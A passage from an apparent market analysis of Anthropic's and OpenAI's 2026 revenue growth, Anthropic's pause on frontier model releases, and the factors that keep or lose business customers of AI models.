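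### When growth moved to OpenAI

In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited by Axios. Within months growth had shifted toward OpenAI, as shown in the next table, which uses each company's own accounting method.

| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| OpenAI's growth on the previous quarter | 18% | nearly 50% |
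| Revenue Anthropic added | $6.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Revenue OpenAI added | about $1.0 billion | about $3.3 billion |
| OpenAI's share of the added revenue | 13% | 38% |

It was the first quarter on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the previous one. The shift came close to a natural experiment, because several things changed at once in OpenAI's favour. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, credited the new models, price cuts and agents. Mowshowitz also mentions that people disliked three Anthropic Opus models in a row, that OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and that Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model, had problems with its data-retention terms.

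Customers redirected their new spending within a single quarter but left most of their existing spending with Anthropic, whose sales stayed roughly level after July. Usage revenue therefore held up through a few months of weaker models, but it largely stopped growing.

The experiment is not clean, because Anthropic was already too large for 144% to last. It was also so short of computing that it rented $5 billion worth at high prices, so it may have been unable to serve all its demand. The weak period was brief. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, up from about $69 billion in August and September. Opus 5.5 came out in September, so the recovery fits Azhar's view that new models drive growth.

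Cape Fear Advisors projects Anthropic's revenue a year ahead at about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, but at $193 billion or more using any of the growth rates measured from the prospectus. If Sacra's October estimate is right, the low projection now implies almost no further growth.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Cape Fear calculates that at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, close to what the company was seeking, between 62% and 69% of the price was for growth that had not yet turned into revenue.

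### What a pause would cost

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop making new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did.

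Existing models remain on sale during the pause, and the newest, Claude Fable 5.2, was only three weeks old when Amodei announced the pause. Opus 5.5 will be six months old in March 2027 and Fable 5.2 in May. A pause of a few weeks should therefore make little difference to revenue.

During a longer gap between releases, Anthropic could lose customers if a rival released a clearly better model, though customers don't leave just because a model is six months old. The third quarter suggests that the immediate effect would be a stall in revenue growth. If Anthropic's run rate stayed at $80 billion for a quarter in which it might otherwise have grown by 16%, it would end up about $13 billion a year lower. Anthropic could withstand one such quarter, but several in a row would be dangerous because it needs to roughly triple its revenue by the late 2020s to meet its computing contracts.

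The calculation leaves out a possible gain. Some businesses may prefer a supplier that holds back models it can't yet make safe, and Anthropic has marketed itself on trust before. There are no figures yet on how much revenue this brings in.

### Using several models at once

Andrey Fradkin's 2025 paper *Demand for LLMs* uses OpenRouter data to examine how users switch between models. He found that new models gained users quickly and that their use levelled off within weeks. Some releases took most of their use from competing models, while others mainly attracted new users. Applications commonly used several models at once.

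Fradkin concluded that developers can keep some demand and pricing power because models have different strengths. A customer that uses Claude for code and Gemini for sorting documents may add a third model without dropping either. That pattern fits the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI grew quickly and Anthropic's sales held up.

The closest thing to a retention rate for individual models comes from a study of 100 trillion tokens, which OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in December 2025. The researchers grouped users by the month in which they first used a model. Most groups shrank fast. Even two unusually loyal groups, those who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those who first used Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, kept only about 40% of their users after five months. The researchers think a model keeps people when it is the first to do a particular job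 well.

Both studies cover a marketplace where changing models can take one line of code, so they overstate how readily a bank would switch. The rankings have kept changing since then. Sacra reports that in the week to August 18, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Token counts don't measure spending, though, and Opus tokens cost far more.

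### Products and in-house models

An embedded application can switch models without its customers noticing much, so its revenue may last longer than its model supplier's. According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November 2026 that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Anthropic lost revenue, but Spellbook's customers could keep using the same product.

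Application makers publish few renewal rates, so the best evidence is still that Cursor kept most of its corporate customers when individual programmers left. But dissatisfied customers may not leave until their contracts come up for renewal, and SpaceX's accounts don't show how many of Cursor's customers renewed.

In-house models become outdated at least as fast as rented ones. Thomson Reuters, for example, has changed the base of its model about every four months. But a company loses no customers by replacing its own model. Lawyers pay Thomson Reuters for CoCounsel and Westlaw, and the company decides which model its products use, so its revenue lasts as long as those products do.

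### What could hold customers in place

Developers are trying to make it harder for customers to leave, partly by storing the information and instructions they provide. Claude can keep a user's project files, its memory of earlier conversations, and reusable instructions that Anthropic calls Skills, none of which a new assistant would have. But the files and instructions are mostly ordinary text that a user can copy, and the people in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey used two or three AI tools side by side. Stored context probably matters more inside a company, where hundreds of employees may have written instructions that nobody has collected in one place.

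Connections to other software give customers less reason to stay than they once seemed to. A company that has linked its calendar, customer records and code to one assistant would rather not do the work again. But Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, its standard for such connections, for anyone to use, and OpenAI and Google adopted it, so a connection built for Claude can often serve a competitor's model too. The standard helped Anthropic's products work with more software, but it also made it easier for customers to switch to a competitor.

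Security approval slows companies down, as Cursor's corporate customers showed, but how much it protects a model developer depends on where the customer buys. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, where a company that has already approved Amazon or Google can often choose another developer's model under the same contract and bill. In that case, the approval protects the cloud provider. Approval can also hurt a developer, as it seems to have done with Fable's data-retention terms.

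Agents may be the hardest thing to move to another model. A business that has spent months adjusting an agent's instructions, tools and tests to one model can't assume that another will behave the same way. Nagle and Yue suspected such a switching cost but could not measure it. It may be shrinking, because coding agents can now do much of the rewriting, even for a customer who wants to leave the company that sells the coding agent.

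Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, a service still in beta, goes further by running customers' agents on its own systems. Anthropic charges 8 cents for each hour an agent is active, on top of the tokens. If the 50-step job from the earlier example took an hour, the fee would add less than 3% to its $2.90 cost. That is too little to matter as income, so the service is probably more valuable to Anthropic as a way to keep customers, since a business that leaves would have to rebuild its agents' working environment, permissions and saved progress somewhere else.
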